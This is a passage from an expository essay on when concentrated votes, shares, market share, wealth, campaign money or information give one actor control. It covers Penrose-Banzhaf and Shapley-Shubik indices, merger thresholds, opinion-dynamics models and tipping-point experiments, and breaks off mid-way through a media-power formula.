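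The two indices diverge when one large voter faces many very small ones. Say the large voter holds a share w of the votes, below one half, and a simple majority wins. If each small voter votes by coin toss, nearly half of their combined weight lands on each side, so the large voter decides the result. As the number of small voters grows, the large voter's Penrose-Banzhaf index approaches 1, however small w is.

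In the random queue, the large voter is pivotal if the small voters ahead of it hold between ½ − w and ½ of all the votes. That range has length w, and the small voters hold 1 − w in total. The large voter is equally likely to stand anywhere in the queue, so the Shapley-Shubik index approaches w/(1 − w).

Petróczy (2026), in *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system*, calculates the power of a voter with 20 percent of the votes as the number of equal small voters grows. The large voter's normalised Penrose-Banzhaf index is 48 percent against 50 small voters, 74 percent against 100 and 98 percent against 200, while its Shapley-Shubik index stays near 25 percent.

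The disagreement comes from whether voters are assumed to share a leaning, which is also why Penrose's bloc was so sensitive to public mood. Kirsch (2017), in *Effectiveness, Decisiveness and Success in Weighted Voting Systems*, shows that the Shapley-Shubik index also follows from a model in which they do. Each voter votes yes with the same probability p, and p is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. A 90-10 split among the small voters is then as likely as a 50-50 split, so a large voter often can't change the result. The table gives both limits and an intermediate case, in which a common mood shifts the share of small voters voting yes with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points.

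| Large voter's share w | Independent voters (Penrose-Banzhaf limit) | Common mood of 10 points | Every leaning equally likely (Shapley-Shubik limit) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1 | 0.42 | 0.11 |
| 0.30 | 1 | 0.97 | 0.43 |
| 0.40 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| 0.49 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.96 |

Every column shows a value of M, and the columns differ only in what they assume about the small voters. A large voter with 30 percent of the votes decides nearly every outcome unless the others regularly produce landslides.

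Felsenthal and Machover add that the indices grew out of different ideas of power. Penrose wanted to measure influence over the result. Shapley and Shubik treated power as a voter's expected share of a prize that the winners divide among themselves, such as the posts in a new government. Most votes have no such prize, since a new law also applies to people who voted against it. In a committee of five, if the others vote by coin toss, each member can change the result with probability 6/16 under majority rule but only 1/16 under unanimity. Each member's Shapley-Shubik index is 1/5 under both rules. Penrose's idea of power seems the right one for determining who directs an outcome, but his assumption that people vote independently is often wrong.

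### How many shares give control of a company

In *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932), Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means used 20 percent as a rough minimum for controlling a large company without owning most of it. The economist Dennis Leech argued in the 1980s that no single percentage would do, because control also depends on how the remaining shares are spread. He instead asked how likely the largest shareholder is to win if the others vote independently. If the largest holds w and the others hold w₁, w₂ and so on, the chance is about

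Φ(w/√(w₁² + w₂² + …)).

Penrose's calculation also works for votes of unequal size. Suppose the largest shareholder has 20 percent. If eighty others have 1 percent each, she wins about 99 percent of the time. If four others also have 20 percent, each of the five wins about 69 percent of the time.

In 2002, Leech compared the Shapley-Shubik and Penrose-Banzhaf indices for a range of British companies with expectations from the literature on corporate control. The Penrose-Banzhaf index matched them much better. According to Petróczy's summary, the Shapley-Shubik index tends to understate the largest shareholder's influence when there are a few big shareholders and many small ones. This supports the idea that a shareholder can control a company with far less than half the shares, but Leech compared the indices with expert opinion and did not observe what happened when large shareholders changed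 their votes. Small shareholders may also vote together if they follow the same advisers.

Many shareholders don't vote at all, which lowers the threshold further. If only half of the other shares are voted, a shareholder with more than a third of the company has a majority of the votes cast.

A company can also deliberately lower the stake needed to decide a vote by issuing some shares with extra votes. At Meta, the owner of Facebook, ordinary Class A shares carry one vote and Class B shares carry ten, as the shareholder group Open MIC notes. PRI's *Disclose Votes by Share Class at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*, which carries the text of a shareholder proposal, says that the founder, Mark Zuckerberg, owns nearly all the Class B shares and so has 61 percent of the votes with roughly 13 percent of the stock. Meta (2026) reported that about 1,758 million Class A and 342 million Class B shares were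 present at its annual meeting of 27 May 2026, with 92.19 percent of all votes between them. At ten votes each, those Class B shares held about 61 percent of all votes, which fits the proposal's figure.

If a founder owns only ten-vote shares and everyone else owns only one-vote shares, he has a majority of the votes once he owns more than one eleventh of the company, or about 9.1 percent. The jump in control still comes at half the votes, but he can reach it with a much smaller share of the company.

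At the May meeting, a proposal about Meta's dual-class structure received 26.5 percent support, according to corpgov's *Meta AGM Results*. If every Class B share voted against it, at least 78 percent of the Class A votes cast were in favour. PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)* reports that supporters of equal voting claimed the backing of 84 percent of outside shareholders in 2024. On any question decided by a simple majority of all votes, M is 1 for Zuckerberg and 0 for all other shareholders combined.

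Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026) reports that Musk held 85.1 percent of the votes at SpaceX when the company filed to list its shares in May 2026, an even larger majority than Zuckerberg's. Both could decide a simple-majority vote alone, but if a decision required two thirds, only Musk could.

### Thresholds created by law

Lawmakers set the quota, which is the share of votes a motion needs to pass. A united group with more than half the votes can pass ordinary laws alone. When a decision needs two thirds, a group with just over one third can block it, so 34 of the 100 United States senators can always stop a treaty. Changing a constitution often takes two thirds, and Hungary's governing party had that many seats when it adopted a new one in 2011. Some rules also let a minority force a meeting. One third of the members of the German Bundestag can require its president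 to convene it.

These thresholds are abrupt, so changing the quota by a single vote can matter. Życzkowski and Słomczyński describe the council of the European Economic Community from 1958 to 1972, in which Germany, France and Italy had four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands two each, and Luxembourg one. A qualified majority was 12 of the 17 votes. Since every other country had an even number of votes, the others could never reach exactly 11, so Luxembourg's vote could never make a difference. With a quota of 13, Luxembourg would have decided the result whenever the others reached exactly 12, which happens in 4 of their 32 possible combinations, so its M would have risen from 0 to 0.125.

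Under simple majority, even a tiny bloc has great influence when the other voters are numerous and vote independently, but a higher quota requires a larger bloc. Suppose a motion needs two thirds of the vote, and a bloc with share w votes yes while countless others each toss a coin. The motion gets w plus half of the rest, or ½ + w/2, which reaches two thirds when w is one third. A bloc with 30 percent of the vote would almost never pass a motion, while one with 36 percent almost always would.

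Under a two-thirds quota, hardly anything passes if the bloc has less than a third of the votes. Kirsch shows that when N equal voters toss coins, the chance of reaching a quota r above one half is at most e^(−2(r − ½)²N). For 100 voters and a two-thirds quota, this bound is about 0.4 percent. If the voters instead share a probability of voting yes that is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, a motion passes about a third of the time, however many voters there are. High quotas are therefore much less of an obstacle when voters tend to agree.

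The International Monetary Fund's Board of Governors, with 191 member countries, usually decides by a simple majority of weighted votes but needs 85 percent for some important decisions. Petróczy calculated every country's normalised Penrose-Banzhaf index for each required majority from 50 to 87 percent. The United States has 16.49 percent of the votes. Its index falls from 23.26 percent when the required majority is 50 percent to 16.93 percent when it is 58 percent, and to 2.90 percent when it is 85 percent, the same as Japan's.

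Petróczy concludes that a quota of 58 or 59 percent would bring the members' power closest to their voting weights. Fewer proposals would pass, however, because the share of possible coalitions that can win falls from about half under simple majority to about 26 percent at a quota of 58 percent.

When a decision needs 85 percent of the votes, the United States can block it alone, because all the other members together have only 83.51 percent. Japan, with 6.14 percent, cannot. Both still have an index of 2.90 percent, because the index is calculated as if each country voted yes or no at random. Under random voting, few motions reach 85 percent, and those that do nearly always pass so narrowly that losing Japan's votes would defeat almost all of them too. The American veto matters most when nearly all the other members agree, which almost never happens under random voting but does happen among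 governments.

Życzkowski and Słomczyński mention two measures by the sociologist James Coleman that separate the power to block a motion from the power to get one passed. At the 85 percent quota, the United States could block every motion that would otherwise pass, but could secure the passage of very few that would otherwise fail. Losing less than a tenth of its votes would be enough to take its share below 15 percent, and it would then lose its guaranteed veto at once.

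Below the quota, a bloc's influence usually grows smoothly with its size, at a rate that depends on how independently the others vote. It jumps when the bloc has enough votes to pass or block a motion alone, and the jump normally reverses as soon as the bloc loses those votes. The exception is a bloc that has used its majority to change the voting rules, because its opponents may then need far more votes to change them back.

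## Money: when one firm or fortune moves the whole

In a shareholders' meeting, control changes hands at half the votes. A market has no such quota, so a seller's control over the price depends on what buyers and rivals do when the seller raises it. In *Market Power in Antitrust Cases* (1981), William Landes and Richard Posner gave a formula for a dominant firm, meaning one large seller surrounded by small rivals:

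L = S/(e_d + e_s(1 − S)).

L is the firm's most profitable mark-up as a fraction of its price, or (price − marginal cost)/price. Marginal cost is the cost of making one more unit. If the firm's most profitable price is $4 and one more unit costs $3 to make, L is 0.25. S is the firm's market share. The elasticity of demand, e_d, is the percentage by which buyers cut their total purchases when the price rises by 1 percent. The elasticity of supply, e_s, is the percentage by which rivals raise their output in response to the same rise.

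The formula follows from counting the dominant firm's lost sales. If the price rises by 1 percent, total purchases fall by e_d percent. Rivals, who have 1 − S of the market, increase their sales by e_s percent, which is e_s(1 − S) percent of the whole market. The dominant firm, whose share is S, loses both amounts, which together equal (e_d + e_s(1 − S))/S percent of its own sales. The best mark-up for any seller is one divided by the percentage of sales it loses when the price rises by 1 percent.

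With e_d = 1.5 and e_s = 1, L is about 0.04 for a firm with 10 percent of the market, 0.25 at 50 percent, and about 0.56 at 90 percent. The table also includes a case in which rivals can expand ten times as readily.

| Market share | L when e_s = 1 | L when e_s = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| 30% | 0.14 | 0.04 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| 70% | 0.39 | 0.16 |
| 90% | 0.56 | 0.36 |
| 100% | 0.67 | 0.67 |

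Neither column contains a jump. But when rivals can expand easily, nearly half of the rise comes in the last tenth of the market, because even a few small competitors hold the price down.

L also measures how far the firm can move the market price. If the firm cuts its output by 10 percent, the price rises by about 0.4 percent when its share is 10 percent and by about 5.6 percent when its share is 90 percent.

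A firm with a high market share can therefore have little control if its rivals can readily expand. The economist John Mayo and his co-authors applied the dominant-firm model to AT&T, which still led the American long-distance telephone market after the government broke the company up in 1984. They estimated how readily AT&T's rivals could expand and concluded that AT&T lacked significant market power. Their estimate was indirect, partly because regulators were still restricting AT&T, so it is weaker evidence than prices in a free market would be.

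### A jump among a few sellers

Landes and Posner assumed that the small rivals take the market price as given. A few large sellers may instead watch one another, and then a jump is possible. Suppose n equal sellers all charge the monopoly price and split the profit. One of them could undercut the rest slightly and take the whole year's profit, after which the others would cut their prices to cost and nobody would earn anything. If each seller values next year's profit at δ times this year's, keeping the price up is worth (1/n)/(1 − δ) of a year's monopoly profit to each. Undercutting is worth 1. The high price can last only if

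n ≤ 1/(1 − δ).

With δ = 0.8, at most five sellers can keep the price up. A fall from six sellers to five could therefore raise the price from cost to the monopoly level, although the five may also keep competing as before. In laboratory markets, Huck, Normann and Oechssler (2004) found some collusion between two firms but none among four or five.

As with the courtiers who wanted a war, the five sellers direct the price only if they have agreed to act together.

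### Cut-offs that regulators choose

Competition authorities nevertheless use exact cut-offs. They usually measure concentration with the Herfindahl index, the sum of the squares of firms' percentage market shares. It is 10,000 for a monopoly, 2,000 for five equal firms and 1,667 for six. If two firms with shares a and b merge, the index rises by 2ab, so a merger between firms with 20 and 5 percent of the market adds 200 points.

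Under the Department of Justice's *Guideline 1*, part of the 2023 United States merger guidelines, the authorities presume that a merger is illegal if it raises the index by more than 100 points and either leaves the index above 1,800 or gives the merged firm over 30 percent of the market. The companies can try to rebut the presumption.

The 1982 guidelines used the same figures, 1,800 and 100. The authorities raised them to 2,500 and 200 in 2010 (Congressional Research Service, 2024), then restored the old figures in 2023, citing "experience and evidence developed since" without specifying what experience or evidence they meant. The 30 percent figure comes from a 1963 Supreme Court ruling in which the judges expressly declined to name the smallest share that would pose a threat. The second Trump administration kept the 2023 guidelines, according to the Global Legal Post, and Mondaq's *Antitrust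 Agency Insights* (2026) still treated them as current in the third quarter of 2026.

European regulators use different thresholds. Suppose a market has firms with 30, 20, 10 and 10 percent and six more with 5 percent each, and the two 10 percent firms merge. The index rises from 1,650 to 1,850. American authorities would presume this merger illegal, though not under their 2010 guidelines. Under the European Commission's 2026 draft guidelines, which Mondaq summarises, it would fall within a safe harbour because the merged firm would have less than 25 percent of the market. It would also qualify on the index, which stays between 1,000 and 2,000 and rises by less than 250. The Commission calls these figures indicative only. The Business Times' *Europe rewrites merger playbook in bid to rival US, China* reported that the Commission was about to adopt the new guidelines, and attributed the overhaul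 to worries about slow growth and a wish for European companies large enough to compete abroad.

The Commission uses another cut-off to decide whether a single firm is dominant. Mondaq's *New EU Guidelines On Abusive Exclusionary Conduct* reports that dominance is generally unlikely below a market share of 40 percent, whereas an earlier draft had suggested that a firm could be dominant with 10 percent. With the elasticities used above, L is 0.19 at 40 percent and 0.04 at 10 percent, and it does not jump at either share. A regulator with limited staff needs some rule for deciding which mergers to investigate, and a round number is easier to apply than an estimate of e_s, but it does not mark the point where a market stops being competitive.

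### Firms large enough to move an economy

A single firm can also affect the output of a whole country. Economists long had good reason to doubt this, because the ups and downs of millions of firms should cancel out. Suppose the output of each of N equal firms varies by 12 percent a year for reasons of its own, such as a strike or a successful product. Total output then varies by 12/√N percent, for the same reason that the margin among Penrose's coin-tossing voters is small. With a million firms, that is 0.012 percent, far too little to explain a recession.

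*The Granular Origins of Aggregate Fluctuations* (Gabaix, 2011) showed that this argument fails if firms are unequal enough. Suppose there are a million firms, and the second-largest is half the size of the largest, the third-largest is one-third the size of the largest, and so on. The largest firm then produces about 7 percent of the total. If each firm again varies by 12 percent, the total varies by about 1.1 percent, roughly ninety times as much as with equal firms.

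How fast fluctuations in the total shrink as the number of firms, N, grows depends on how quickly large firms become rare. Gabaix takes the fraction of firms larger than x to be proportional to x^(−ζ), so doubling x divides the number of larger firms by 2^ζ. If ζ is above 2, the fluctuations shrink as 1/√N. If ζ is between 1 and 2, they shrink more slowly, as 1/N^(1 − 1/ζ), and if ζ is 1, they shrink only as 1/ln N. Robert Axtell estimated in 2001 that ζ was about 1.06 for American firms, close to this last case.

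Gabaix estimated that productivity changes specific to each of the 100 largest US firms explain about one third of the variation in the country's output growth. To isolate those changes, he subtracted the average productivity growth of large firms from each firm's own. This removes shocks that affect all large firms equally, but not shocks that affect the largest ones most, so one third may be too high. Di Giovanni and Levchenko (2012) used the same mechanism to help explain why small countries have less stable economies than large ones.

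Like Popper's buyer of a hundred houses, a very large firm can have a large effect on the economy but little control over that effect. Gabaix mentions a special dividend that Microsoft paid in December 2004, which was so large that it raised that month's growth in Americans' personal income from 0.6 percent to 3.7 percent. Microsoft's directors could have prevented the jump by keeping the money, but they were trying to return cash to shareholders, and the jump was a side effect. Nokia contributed 1.6 percentage points to Finland's growth in 2000. When its phones later lost out to the iPhone, it hurt the Finnish economy badly, though nobody at Nokia wanted that.

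### How one fortune can absorb a share of everything

Fortunes can become extremely unequal even when every trade is fair. Physicists and mathematicians study this with the yard-sale model, in which randomly chosen pairs of people bet a fixed fraction of the poorer one's wealth on a coin toss. If the fraction is 20 percent, a person with $100 who wins a bet against someone richer has $120, and losing the next one leaves her with $96. She also ends up with $96 if she loses first and then wins. Her average gain from each bet is zero, but an equal number of wins and losses leaves her poorer. Someone a thousand times richer risks only a tiny share of their wealth in the same bets. If the trading continues long enough, one person ends up with nearly everything.

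Bruce Boghosian and colleagues made two additions to this model in *Oligarchy as a Phase Transition* (2015). One is redistribution, in which everybody regularly pays a fraction r of their wealth into a pool that is then shared equally. The other is an advantage for the rich. The coin favours the richer trader, by an amount that grows with the gap in wealth and with a number a. (A rich person might get cheaper loans or better advice, for example.)

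If a is no larger than r, the richest person's share of all wealth shrinks towards zero as the population grows. If a is larger than r, the richest person holds

1 − r/a

of all wealth, however many people there are. An advantage 10 percent larger than redistribution gives one person about 9 percent of everything. If it is twice as large, one person has half.

There is a true threshold at a = r, but the fortune's share doesn't jump there. It rises steadily from zero as a increases beyond r. Physicists call such a change a second-order phase transition. It is reversible in the long run, because raising r or lowering a shrinks the fortune again.

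The threshold lies in the balance between advantage and redistribution, so it concerns how wealth becomes concentrated, not whether a concentrated fortune directs anything. Nobody in the model makes a decision, and even a person with half of all the wealth gains or loses by coin toss. Boghosian and colleagues also leave out production, saving and inheritance, so the formula is a poor guide to any real fortune. They also hold r fixed. If the richest person could use the fortune to get taxes cut, r would fall as the fortune grew, and the change might then show hysteresis. The threshold could therefore matter much more if wealth buys political influence.

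### Do governments follow the rich?

The best-known attempt to measure this influence is *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), by the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page. They collected 1,779 questions from national surveys between 1981 and 2002 that asked whether people favoured a particular change in federal policy. For each question, they estimated support among people at the middle of the income distribution and at the 90th percentile. They also counted how many of the most powerful interest groups supported or opposed the change, then checked whether the government adopted it within four years.

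Gilens and Page found that policy changes with more support from middle-income people were adopted more often, but this support made almost no difference once they held the preferences of affluent people and interest groups constant. The government adopted a change about 18 percent of the time when one in five affluent people favoured it, and about 45 percent of the time when four in five did.

The difference between those figures, 0.27, looks like Dahl's M, but Gilens and Page observed what happened and couldn't change anyone's opinion to see whether policy changed too. Affluent people may be what Dahl called chameleons, who happen to favour what officials would have done anyway. All the factors together explained only about 7 percent of the variation in what the government did.

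Other critics pointed out that the two income groups usually agree. In *When Do the Rich Win?*, Branham, Soroka and Wlezien (2017) used the same data and found that majorities of both groups agreed on 1,594 of the 1,779 questions. On the other 185, the rich got the result they wanted 53 percent of the time and the middle 47 percent, and the groups' levels of support differed by only about 11 percentage points on average. Omar Bashir (2015) used simulations to argue that when preferences overlap this much, Gilens and Page's method tends to underestimate the influence of the middle.

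Gilens and Page anticipated part of this. They accepted that ordinary people often get what they want, but thought it happened because the affluent wanted the same thing. If so, middle-income people would appear to have influence they lack. The data can't easily settle the matter, because the two explanations differ only on the 185 proposals where the groups disagreed, and few of those disagreements were sharp. I would not infer from a 53–47 split that the rich decide American policy, but it is equally hard to infer that they don't, since the surveys covered only proposals that somebody had raised.

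Even if Gilens and Page are right, they have not found a directing group. People at the 90th percentile are mostly well-paid professionals, and these millions of people have no means of acting together. The study also compares levels of support, not levels of wealth concentration, so it can't show whether influence jumps when a few people own more.

### AI money in the 2026 elections

Campaign spending is a case where a few donors have definite aims. In the United States, a committee called a super PAC may spend unlimited sums on advertising as long as it doesn't coordinate with a candidate. Investors and executives in the AI industry launched one called Leading the Future in 2025, with more than $100 million in commitments. Its funders include the venture capital firm a16z, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the AI company Perplexity. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, has helped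 fund groups that favour stricter rules for AI.

The two sides spent against each other in the Democratic primary of 23 June 2026 for New York's 12th congressional district, in Manhattan. One candidate, the state legislator Alex Bores, had sponsored the RAISE Act, a New York law that requires AI developers to be more open about safety. A week before the vote, *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026) reported that Leading the Future had spent more than $7 million against him. Groups partly funded by Anthropic had spent more than $10 million in his favour, and Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire who had invested in Anthropic, had pledged another $3.5 million.

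Bores lost to Micah Lasher by 35 percent to 39. Transformer's *What Alex Bores' defeat tells us about AI politics* puts the AI committees' total spending at over $27 million, with more than $8 million of it against Bores and well over twice as much for him. The committees opposing Bores spent less and got the result they wanted, but Lasher had been the favourite from the start. The district's retiring congressman and the governor both endorsed him, and the former mayor Michael Bloomberg backed him with at least $10 million.

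No one's money clearly decided this race. Lasher might have won without Leading the Future, and some observers thought its attacks had helped Bores by making him better known. In his victory speech, Lasher said he would not take his cues from either of the AI companies. In another race, in April 2025, Elon Musk and groups he funded spent over $20 million on a Wisconsin Supreme Court seat, and their candidate lost by about ten points.

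Researchers who compare winners' and losers' budgets face the chameleon problem again, because donors like to back likely winners. Steven Levitt (1994) tried to avoid it by studying pairs of candidates for Congress who ran against each other more than once, so their personal appeal stayed roughly the same while their spending changed. He found that extra spending had very little effect on the vote.

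Money can still affect politicians who are not in the race. Transformer compares the campaign against Bores with that of Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that spent more than $40 million in 2024 against Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, who lost. Making an example of one politician warns others that they might be targeted too if they oppose the industry. Bores himself warned that the spending would deter legislators from regulating AI. If it did, the effect would be bills that nobody introduced, much like the air pollution rules that Gary was slow to adopt, and a study of election results would not detect it. Lasher's speech suggests that he was not deterred, but he gave it just after winning.

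### Votes that index funds seldom use

The largest shareholders in many American companies are fund managers who rarely try to direct them. An index fund buys shares in every company on a list, such as the 500 large companies in the S&P 500, and its manager votes those shares on behalf of the investors. BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street dominate the index fund business. BlackRock alone managed about $14 trillion of assets of all kinds at the end of 2025. Lucian Bebchuk and Scott Hirst calculated that at the end of 2021 the three managers together held a median of 21.9 percent of the shares in S&P 500 companies, and 24.9 percent of the votes cast at annual meetings.

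By the last section's reasoning about blocs, a quarter of the votes would decide almost any question on which the other shareholders were divided. The managers occasionally show that they have this power. In 2021 a small fund called Engine No. 1, which owned about 0.02 percent of ExxonMobil, won three board seats against the company's wishes after all three managers voted for some of the fund's candidates.

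Fund managers usually don't use that capacity. Vanguard reported that its funds supported none of the 400 environmental and social shareholder proposals at American companies in the 2024 proxy season. One reason is that managers earn little from intervening. If pressure from a manager whose funds hold 8 percent of a company raised the company's value by $1 billion, the funds would gain $80 million, but at a fee of 0.05 percent the manager would earn only an extra $40,000 a year in fees.

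Regulation discourages them too. In February 2025, Securities and Exchange Commission staff said that a large shareholder that pressures management may lose the right to use the simpler disclosure form for passive investors. BlackRock and Vanguard briefly stopped meeting companies while they studied the guidance. Some managers have also begun to let their investors choose how to vote, which reduces the managers' own capacity to influence companies.

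The three managers are separate firms and don't always agree, so their combined share overstates what any one of them could do. Their holdings may still affect prices, even if none of them intends it. Azar, Schmalz and Tecu (2018) studied airlines whose largest shareholders also own shares in their competitors, and estimated that this overlap raised ticket prices by 3 to 7 percent. An airline that starts a price war with a competitor hurts shareholders who own both. Dennis, Gerardi and Schenone (2022) re-examined the evidence and found no such effect, so the estimate is too uncertain to rely on.

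When one seller faces many small rivals, then, its control over the price grows smoothly with its market share. If those rivals can expand easily, that control grows most steeply near monopoly. A sudden jump in control is plausible when only a few sellers remain and each watches the others. In politics, neither the surveys nor the election results show a level of wealth or spending at which donors begin to decide what governments do.

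## Information: how much of it one source must control to shift opinion

Campaign donors mostly buy advertising, which works only if it changes what people think or do. The share of information one source must supply to do that depends on how people respond to what they hear. If they shift their views a little towards everything they hear, even a small source has some effect. If they keep a habit until enough people around them have dropped it, a small source may have almost no effect until it reaches a tipping point.

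### When people average what they hear

The statistician Morris DeGroot published a simple model of gradual influence in 1974. Each person starts with an opinion that a number can express, such as the right rate of income tax. In every round, each person replaces that opinion with a weighted average of the opinions of the people he or she listens to. In symbols,

p(t) = T p(t − 1),

where p(t) lists everybody's opinions after round t, and T is a table of the weights each person gives to everyone else. Each person's weights add up to 1. If everyone can influence everyone else, at least through intermediaries, opinions nearly always converge on one value.

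That value is a weighted average of people's starting opinions, and each person's weight measures their influence. In *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds* (2007; journal version 2010), Golub and Jackson assumed that each person starts with the true answer plus an independent error. They showed that, as the group grows, everyone converges on the truth if and only if the influence of the most influential person shrinks to zero, because otherwise that person's error continues to affect the result.

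One person can shift a whole group's opinion through popularity alone. When all contacts are mutual and people weigh their contacts equally, a person's influence on the group's final opinion is her number of contacts divided by the total for everyone in the group. Suppose every resident of a town listens to ten neighbours and the mayor, and the mayor listens to every resident. Each resident has 11 contacts and the mayor has as many as there are residents, so her influence is 1/12 however large the town is. The town's final opinion shifts in proportion to her first guess, by a twelfth of a point for each point. If her guess is 12 points too high and the residents' guesses are right on average, the whole town ends up 1 point too high.

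A town may agree quickly because its residents listen to the mayor, so quick agreement doesn't show that they are right. The residents in DeGroot's model also never change how much weight they give each person's opinion. If five neighbours repeat something the mayor told them, a resident treats it as five separate opinions. Real people sometimes notice the repetition, so the model probably exaggerates the mayor's influence.

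### A source that never changes its mind

A state broadcaster can ignore everyone else's opinions. In *Opinion Dynamics with Random Actions and a Stubborn Agent*, Abrahamsson, Danev and Larsson (2019) added one source whose opinion never changes to DeGroot's model. They proved that everyone eventually adopts that opinion, as long as the ordinary people all influence one another and at least one of them gives the source any weight.

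Suppose the source supplies a share s of what everyone hears. In each round, the public moves a fraction s of the way toward the source's position, so (1 − s)^t of the original gap remains after t rounds. If public opinion starts at 0 and a source with a 10 percent share holds a position of 100, public opinion moves to 10 after one round, 19 after two and about 27 after three. The gap halves every ln 2/(−ln(1 − s)) rounds.

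| Source's share of what people hear | Rounds needed to halve the gap | Gap closed after 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 693 | 10% |
| 1% | 69 | 63% |
| 10% | 6.6 | over 99.9% |

There is no threshold here, because a larger share only makes the source win sooner. If a round lasts a week, a source with a 1 percent share halves the disagreement in about sixteen months, but one with 0.1 percent takes thirteen years, and people may be debating a different issue by then.

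The source wins people over completely only if they stop giving any weight to their original opinions. In a version of the model by Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen, people keep giving those opinions some weight. Someone who gives 5 percent to her original opinion and 5 percent to the source ends up halfway between the two, if the people around her do the same. The source's final effect then also rises smoothly with its share.

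### Habits that tip

Averaging suits opinions that come in degrees, but it poorly describes how people choose greetings, words or messaging apps. In those choices, people want to match those around them and can't usefully adopt part of a new habit.

*Social consensus through the influence of committed minorities* (Xie, Sreenivasan and colleagues, 2011) models people who switch between two opinions, A and B, and can temporarily hold both. A randomly chosen speaker voices one of his opinions to a randomly chosen listener. If the listener already holds that opinion, both drop any other opinion they have. If not, she adds it to the one she has. Everyone starts with B except a committed minority who never give up A.

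Hearing A once rarely converts someone who holds B. She then holds both opinions, and if she hears B next, she drops A. When few people voice A, she is unlikely to hear it a second time before she hears B. But each convert also voices A, so conversions become easier as they accumulate.

In a very large group, the tipping point comes when the committed minority is 9.8 percent of the population. Just below it, the group settles into a state in which about 65 percent still hold only B, while just above it everyone ends up with A. In a group of limited size, a chance run of conversations always brings everyone to A eventually, even below the tipping point. Above the tipping point, the expected wait grows only with the logarithm of the group's size, but below it the wait grows exponentially, so in a population of millions B is effectively never displaced.

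The model also has hysteresis. Once everybody holds only A, nobody voices B, so the group keeps A even if the committed members leave. *The Emergence of Consensus* (2017), a survey by the physicist Andrea Baronchelli, notes that most models treat consensus as permanent once a group reaches it. Outside the models, consensus can be fragile, as changing attitudes to unmarried couples living together show.

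Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, tested the idea on 194 people recruited online and divided into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, the computer paired people at random and showed each pair a photograph of a face. Both partners typed a name for it, earning money if the names matched and losing money if they didn't. Players saw only their partner's choice and didn't know how many others were in the group, yet every group soon settled on one name.

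The researchers then added confederates who always typed a different name. In five groups the confederates made up less than 25 percent, and in the other five they made up 25 to 31 percent. In the groups with smaller minorities, an average of only 6 percent of the other players were using the new name by the last round. In the groups with larger minorities, between 72 and 100 percent of the other players switched when the minority was 25 to 27 percent, and all of them switched when it was 31 percent. In one pair of groups, the minority that succeeded had only one more confederate than the minority that failed.

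The largest minority that failed was 21 percent and the smallest that succeeded was 25 percent, so Dahl's M went from near 0 to near 1 somewhere in between. The researchers chose the new name and the confederates carried out their plan, so the new convention in the successful groups was directed, even though the players experienced it as ordinary coordination. Ten small groups are too few to locate the threshold precisely, but the result is strong evidence that such thresholds exist. These minorities also differ from Penrose's voting bloc, which gains influence with its first members.

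Baronchelli, who worked on this experiment, later ran a similar one on language models. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) formed groups of 24 or 48 copies of one model, paired the copies at random and rewarded them for choosing the same letter. Each copy could see its last few interactions but had no information about the wider group. After the group had agreed on a letter, the researchers added copies that always chose a different one.

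The critical share of committed copies ranged from 2 percent (one copy out of 48) to 67 percent, depending on the model and on which letter the group started with. In groups of Llama 3.1, copies that had all been using the less favoured letter switched to the other without any committed minority. Yet copies tested with no memory of earlier rounds showed no significant preference between the two letters. The preference appeared only after a few interactions, because the copies responded differently to equivalent histories of success and failure. Testing one copy alone would therefore not have revealed how easily the group could switch letters.

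### Why there is no universal percentage

Memory is one reason the threshold varies. Suppose each player remembers her last twelve partners and adopts the new name if at least seven of them used it. When only the confederates use it, her chance of switching in a given round is about 1 in 70 if they are 25 percent of the group, but only about 1 in 1,500 if they are 15 percent. If she remembers just three partners and follows the majority, her chance with a 15 percent minority is 6 percent. In Centola and colleagues' own model, shorter memories likewise lowered the threshold, and even with very long memories it stayed well below half. They stressed that 25 percent was not universal, and that people in real life may be emotionally attached to a convention in a way their players were not.

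The size of the minority needed to shift opinion also depends on how actively its members communicate. In *Committed activists and the reshaping of status-quo social consensus*, Mistry, Zhang and colleagues (2015) modelled people with different tendencies to communicate. A minority of the most active communicators needed about a tenth as many members as a randomly chosen one. Divisions between political camps made it harder for any minority to win over the whole population.

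Observers of real societies have proposed that changing conventions in corporate leadership requires a share of women between 30 and 40 percent. Ashery and colleagues cite claims that as little as 0.3 percent of a population can set off a change in language or customs. Such cases are hard to compare with laboratory experiments because nobody controls how often the activists speak or what else changes at the same time.

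An actor with enough money can also create a minority. Centola and colleagues mention research on China's "50 Cent Party", whose members the government has reportedly encouraged to post anonymously on social media to celebrate the nation and distract readers from grievances. If a few hundred employees with thousands of accounts write a quarter of the messages in a forum, other users might respond as though a quarter of the members had changed their habits. Whether those users would tip depends on the conditions above.

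### How far a media owner could swing an election

The economist Andrea Prat proposed a way to bound an owner's influence without assuming how gullible voters are. His index, published in *Media Power* (2018), starts from attention shares. A person who follows only one news source gives it all her attention, while someone who follows ten gives each a tenth. An owner's attention share is the average across all voters, so a website that many people visit alongside a dozen others counts for less than a channel that is the only news source for as many people.

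Prat then considers the worst case. The owner's outlets report only what helps one candidate, every other outlet is honest, and voters believe everything. In the simplest version, all voters divide their attention in the same way. If the candidate would have won a share v of the vote under honest reporting, and the owner has a share a of everyone's attention, the candidate now gets (1 − a)v + a. Setting this equal to one half shows that the owner can overturn an honest defeat by a margin of up to

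a/(1 − a).

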